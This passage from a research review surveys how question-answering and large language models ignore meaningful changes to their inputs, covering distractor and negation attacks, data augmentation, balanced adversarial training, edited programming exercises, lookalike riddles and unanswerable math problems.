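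Lewis and Fan built one such set for numbers, one for dates and one for people, each with about 1,000 training and 1,000 test questions. The older models they tested were misled. On numbers, BiDAF reached an F1 of 42.1, not far above the 35.1 from always choosing the first number in the passage.

Augmentation ought to help here, because if the training data also contain "How many seats does Wembley Stadium have?" with the label NoAnswer, finding the only number is no longer enough. Welbl and colleagues trained BERT Base on the biased sets with and without augmentation. As a control, they also mixed the training and test questions and split them again, which removed the bias from the training data. The F1 scores were as follows.

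| Answer type | Biased data | Biased data with augmentation | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

The largest gain, reported in the paper's abstract, is 10.9 points on numbers. Since a NoAnswer output scores zero on all of these questions, the gains must come from choosing better spans. This is the best evidence in the study that augmentation makes a model use more of the question. However, augmentation closes only about a third of the gap to the unbiased model on numbers and dates, and less than a quarter on people.

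The result for people is also fragile. Welbl and colleagues set aside 40% of each test set for development, leaving about 600 questions per type, few enough that a difference of three or four points could be chance. When they repeated the experiment with the original split, the gain on people nearly vanished (72.5 to 72.8) and the gain on dates shrank to 2.4 points. The score on numbers still rose by 10 points, from 54.5 to 64.5.

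Lewis and Fan's own model, which did not use BERT, did slightly better on numbers, at 67.6. It learns to predict the question from the answer, and at test time it chooses the answer that best accounts for every word of the question, so "Mercer Hall" matters even when the passage contains only one number. The augmented BERT scored higher on dates and people.

The second test used AddSent and AddOneSent, the distractor sets from Jia and Liang. Augmentation raised the F1 of BERT Large from 66.0 to 70.3 on AddSent and from 74.9 to 76.5 on AddOneSent. Exact match rose by 2.7 points on AddSent but by only 0.1 on AddOneSent.

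These gains are weaker evidence of better reading in general, because AddSent's distractors also rely on swapped names, which the augmented model was trained to detect. But the gains show that training on altered questions also helps with altered passages, and that the model's greater tendency to output NoAnswer did not cancel the benefit.

### NoAnswer at any sign of contradiction

Later work on these distractors suggests that training on unanswerable questions has a side effect. Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, argue that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 tend to output NoAnswer at any sign of contradiction between the question and an added sentence, even though the correct answer is still in the passage.

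The evidence comes from an earlier study by the same two researchers and others, *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2023). They trained BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT (a BERT variant pretrained to predict whole spans) on either SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0, then added distractors similar to those in AddOneSent. On answerable questions, RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell from an F1 of 84.8 to 58.0, while RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 1.1 fell from 91.5 to 70.5. Training on unanswerable questions appeared to have made the model less robust.

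The types of error suggest that the SQuAD 2.0 model had become better at choosing between spans, but that an excess of NoAnswer outputs hid the improvement. Under attack, it switched from a correct answer to NoAnswer on 20.5% of questions and to a wrong span on only 8.0%. The SQuAD 1.1 model, which has no NoAnswer option, switched to a wrong span on 24.5%. When Tran and colleagues removed the NoAnswer option from the SQuAD 2.0 model, it scored 75.1 under attack, compared with 70.5 for the SQuAD 1.1 model.

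The same may be true of the augmented BERT model. Removing its NoAnswer option on answerable questions would show whether the drop from 77.1 to 72.2 comes from worse spans or from unnecessary NoAnswer outputs. Welbl and colleagues did not report this comparison. The biased-data results make the second explanation more likely, because augmentation improved the choice of span in those experiments.

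Tran and Kretchmar's 2024 test used AddOneSent distractors and a second type, the negation attack, which adds a sentence that closely resembles the question but contains the word "not". One passage places the Colorado River to the east, and the question asks which body of water is found there. The added sentence says that "Sea" is the name of the water body "found to the not east". A reader can ignore this clumsy sentence, but negated distractors lowered the models' F1 on answerable questions from 83.3 to 29.7, averaged over the same three types of model. AddOneSent distractors lowered it to 55.4.

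Their remedy has two parts. The first is a new loss that trains the model to give every position a negative score when the question is unanswerable, instead of treating NoAnswer as another candidate span. The model outputs NoAnswer if its best span scores below zero. The second adds a sentence with a different, invented answer to the passages of about 20% of the answerable questions, and counts both answers as correct during training. Conflicting statements in a passage then no longer reliably indicate that the label is NoAnswer.

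With both parts, the average drop under the two attacks shrank from 40.7 points to 13.2. The invented answers were responsible for this, because the drop was 41.3 with the new loss alone. The new loss mainly helped with unanswerable questions that were not written to resemble answerable questions about the passage. F1 on ordinary SQuAD 2.0 questions fell from 83.3 to 78.4 for answerable ones and rose from 76.1 to 81.1 for unanswerable ones, almost exactly the same trade-off as with augmentation in 2020.

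The criticism applies only in part to the 2020 defences. An undersensitivity attack leaves the passage unchanged, and when a question names Oppenheimer instead of Fort Caroline, the mismatch is a good reason to output NoAnswer. Outputting NoAnswer because of a mismatch does harm when the passage also contains the correct answer. Augmentation could well strengthen this habit, because it adds many more questions in which a small mismatch always means NoAnswer. But the augmented model improved on AddSent, where passages contain both a mismatch and the correct answer.

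That improvement may not extend beyond names. The altered questions Welbl and colleagues used in training only swapped names, so they gave the model no examples of an added "not". The negation attack would therefore be a harder test of the augmented model than AddSent was. Tran and Kretchmar tested models with ordinary SQuAD 2.0 training, not models trained with the 2020 defences.

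## From 2021 to 2026: the same failure in later models

Training on unanswerable questions can make a model drop a correct answer as soon as it detects a mismatch. Conversely, a model that learns to ignore changes that don't matter may also ignore some that do. In the extreme case, a model that gives the same output for every input is never oversensitive but is as undersensitive as possible.

### The trade-off with oversensitivity

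Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on classifiers for handwritten digits. Their program took an image of one digit, found the most similar image of a different digit, and copied just enough of its pixels into the first to change the digit shown. People read the result as a different digit in 55 of 100 cases. On those images, an ordinary classifier's answer matched the human reading 54% of the time, compared with 38% for a classifier designed to withstand changes to a few pixels.

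The pattern has exceptions. Another robust classifier, ABS, agreed with people on 58% of the images, slightly more than the ordinary classifier did. In a second attack, which could change every pixel by a limited amount, the ordinary classifier was wrong on every successful image, so that attack is no evidence that the defences made matters worse.

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) looked for the same trade-off in BERT and RoBERTa. They used two tasks, natural language inference and deciding whether two questions from Quora are duplicates. Their synonym attack, which tests oversensitivity, replaces any number of words with synonyms and succeeds if the model's output changes. Their antonym attack, which tests undersensitivity, replaces one word with an antonym and succeeds if the output stays the same. For example, BERT judged two questions about the difference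 between analog and digital systems to be duplicates, with 92.2% confidence. After the antonym attack changed "difference" to "sameness" in one of them, BERT still judged them to be duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

They compared ordinary training with three alternatives. A2T is conventional adversarial training on synonym swaps. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms throughout training. Their own method, balanced adversarial training, uses both synonyms and antonyms. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the inference task, so lower is better.

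| Training | BERT, synonym | BERT, antonym | RoBERTa, synonym | RoBERTa, antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| A2T | 21.7 | 56.5 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| Balanced (triplet version) | 25.7 | 34.3 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

Some ways of reducing oversensitivity increase undersensitivity more than others. SAFER made both models much less oversensitive and somewhat more undersensitive. A2T showed little sign of this trade-off. Its antonym results on inference barely differ from those of ordinary training, and on the Quora task it lowered BERT's antonym rate from 44.9% to 36.3%.

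Balanced training works on the model's internal representations of sentences. For each original sentence x, a program makes one version xₛ with synonyms and one version xₐ with an antonym. The triplet version then adds this term to the usual loss, with a weight:

max(0, d(x, xₛ) + m − d(x, xₐ))

Here d is the distance between two representations, and m is a margin. The term is zero only if the antonym version is at least m farther from the original than the synonym version is. Chen and colleagues got their best results with m close to 1. Their distances run from 0 to 1, so a margin of 1 pushes the synonym version as close to the original as possible and the antonym version as far away as possible.

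The method beat ordinary training on both attacks, and BERT's accuracy on unaltered inference examples barely changed (84.0% before, 84.7% after). SAFER remained far better against synonyms. The antonym gains may be narrower than they look, because the training and test swaps came from the same word lists, as with the rule-made questions of 2018.

The 2020 defences train against undersensitivity alone, so they could make a model oversensitive. Welbl and colleagues did not test whether paraphrasing a question changes a defended model's correct answer. Chen and colleagues found that synonym attacks succeeded only slightly more often when they gave antonyms more weight in another version of their loss, which suggests that the side effect could be small. The risk is probably greatest when a question uses a second name for the same thing, such as "America" for "the United States", because data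 augmentation teaches the model that a new name nearly always means NoAnswer.

### Edited programming problems

BERT and RoBERTa choose a span or a label, while large language models write their answers freely. Their training data also include many well-known problems and their solutions, so researchers have tested large language models by altering a familiar problem and checking whether the model still gives the original solution.

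Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, did this with 50 programming exercises from the website LeetCode. They tested three standard models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three that reason at length before answering (o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They edited each exercise up to ten times in succession, in one of three ways:

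- Deletion removes a tenth of the words at each step.
- Jargon replaces an ordinary word with an obscure technical one, such as "characters" with "phonemes".
- A lexical flip swaps a word that determines the task, such as "max" with "min".

The models wrote 11,853 programs. Ismailov and Asanova ran each program on the tests for the original exercise. A pass means the program still solves the old problem, and they counted a failure as adapting to the new one. They also ran every kind of edit twice, once with the function's descriptive name and once with the neutral name "solved". The table gives the percentage of programs that still passed.

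| Edit | Descriptive name kept | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 85 | 65 |
| Jargon | 56 | 46 |
| Lexical flip | 46 | 34 |

With the name in place, the three standard models adapted to lexical flips only 54% of the time. To save money, Ismailov and Asanova ran the reasoning models only with the name hidden. The 54% is an average over exercises with different numbers of flips. By the tenth step, fewer than 30% of most standard models' programs still passed, so the models presumably adapted to a single flip less than 54% of the time.

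Counting a program as adapted if it fails the old tests is generous, because it can also fail by being wrong, and 8–15% of the unedited exercises already went unsolved. However, some edits may have left the old solution correct. Keeping the function name also creates a contradiction. If the name mentions a maximum and the description asks for a minimum, either could be the mistake, and a programmer might reasonably follow the name. The results with the name hidden are therefore better evidence of undersensitivity. With the name hidden, about a third of the programs still solved the old problem after a flip.

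The deletion results are harder to interpret. Ismailov and Asanova report an 85% pass rate even after deleting 90% of the text, but they describe removing 10% of the remaining words at each step, which would leave about 35% after ten steps. Users also often want a model to recover the intended task from a damaged description.

Longer reasoning did not help. When the name was hidden, the reasoning models returned to the old solution slightly more often than the standard ones, by 4.0 percentage points for jargon and 1.6 points for flips, though the difference for flips was not statistically significant. Their explanations changed more than their programs. In an exercise about counting runs of non-space characters, one reasoning model repeated the new word "morphemes" in its explanation and then wrote the usual code, which splits the text at spaces.

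### Riddles and puzzles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered riddles so that the obvious answer became the right one. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, which is simply the day after he arrived.

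They gave 30 such pairs to nine models, ten times each. The models were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro from Google, and the open models Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.5 397B and DeepSeek V3.1. Average accuracy was 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the lookalikes. Of the errors on lookalikes, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

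The 100 people tested showed the opposite pattern, answering 50.5% of genuine riddles and 80.5% of lookalikes correctly. This is partly because people preferred literal answers, which helps on lookalikes whether or not they are read carefully. But people also adjusted more to the wording than the models did. They looked for a trick in 63.3% of genuine riddles and 11.6% of lookalikes, while the models did so in 82.7% and 49.7%. People were also less able to rely on memory, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded responses from participants who already knew the riddle.

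Accuracy fell much more for some models than for others. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% to 34.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%, which is above the human score on lookalikes. None of the nine models used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the results do not show how the same models would do with time to reason.

Three studies from 2025 found similar failures in older models, including some that reasoned at length. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with small edits. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 74.2% for OpenAI's o3, from 93.8% to 62.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 75.3% to 19.6% for GPT-4o. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles of 59.7%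 for o3, 58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29.5% for GPT-4o. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), including Minervini, framed trivial counting questions as famous paradoxes. They found that o3 did better when extra distracting text made the framing harder to recognise.

Developers have released stronger models since these tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's result suggests that the newest ones may fail less often.

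### Reasoning models on unanswerable problems

The closest recent counterpart to a model's failure to return NoAnswer comes from mathematics. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on problems that other researchers had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. In one problem, the task is to evaluate an expression containing ⊗, but the operation is never defined. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked sufficient information.

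The five models were small (7 to 14 billion parameters): Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and three models trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, one based on Llama and two on Qwen. The share of problems they correctly declined ranged from 16.9% for the Llama model to 54.2% for Qwen3-14B. On the rest, they either invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

In many of these failures, the models had detected the flaw. When the researchers interrupted models stuck in long reasoning and asked for an answer, the models correctly answered "I don't know" in more than half of the cases. The models could often explain the flaw too, although the prompt for an explanation already stated that the problem was unanswerable. In a stronger test, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, it could usually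 distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy.

The researchers then monitored this internal signal and intervened during reasoning to encourage the model to decline. The share of unanswerable problems that the models declined rose to between 60.9% and 78.2%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. No comparable experiment tested whether BERT's internal activity in 2020 also reflected the swapped name. If it did, some of BERT's failures may have arisen only when it chose an answer.

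### Matching a span or recalling a solution

Both the 2020 models and later ones kept their old answers when the input changed, but probably for different reasons. BERT seems to have picked a span of the right type from the passage without using the rest of the question. The best evidence for this is Sugawara and colleagues' test using only the first words of each question, and BERT's low scores after training on Lewis and Fan's biased datasets.

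Recall explains the 2020 results less well. BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, so it could have absorbed some of the facts that SQuAD asks about. But name swaps also succeeded on many questions in NewsQA, which is based on news articles. And BERT could not have been recalling a fact when it answered a question about proof systems with "Catholic orthodoxy". Type matching doesn't explain that answer well either, since a religion is not a proof system. Sometimes the model may just have returned whichever span stood out in the passage.

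An experiment by Malek and colleagues gives direct evidence of recall in the later models. They rewrote 64 of their trivial puzzles in a new setting with the same logic, turning chameleons that change colour into football fans who change teams. All nine models they tested this way did better, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%. The new setting should not have helped if the models had failed because they couldn't follow the logic. The evidence is weak for o3, which rose from 75% to 80%, a difference of about three puzzles.

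Fascendini and colleagues tested memory more directly by giving each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The more of a riddle's text a model could reproduce, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the lookalike. But memory does not make the error inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost verbatim, yet their scores on the lookalikes differed by more than 50 points.

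In the programming study, hiding a familiar function name made models less likely to return to the old solution, which fits the same explanation. This is weaker evidence, because the name also gives information about the task.

Minervini has since studied a related conflict, in which the passage changes and the question stays the same. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), with Minervini as last author, gave Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B passages that contradicted answers the models had learned in training. On the NQSwap question set, the models gave the memorised answer 22–27% of the time and the passage's answer 42–46%. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once, to find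 the features that best predicted whether the model would give the passage's answer or the memorised one. While the model was answering, they added the features linked to the source they wanted it to use and subtracted those linked to the other. Steering towards the passage raised the share of answers taken from it to 69–78%, and steering towards memory raised the share of memorised answers to 44–48%. The method needs no further training of the language model, but it needs a suitable autoencoder and someone to decide which source to trust.

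Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, writes that language models often ignore a passage that conflicts with what they learned in training. In Minervini's experiments this was the less common outcome, though still a frequent one. According to *Task Matters* (2025), such conflicts substantially impair performance on tasks that rely on stored knowledge but have little effect on tasks that need hardly any. Finding a span in a supplied passage takes little stored knowledge, so memory probably played only a small part in the failures of 2020.
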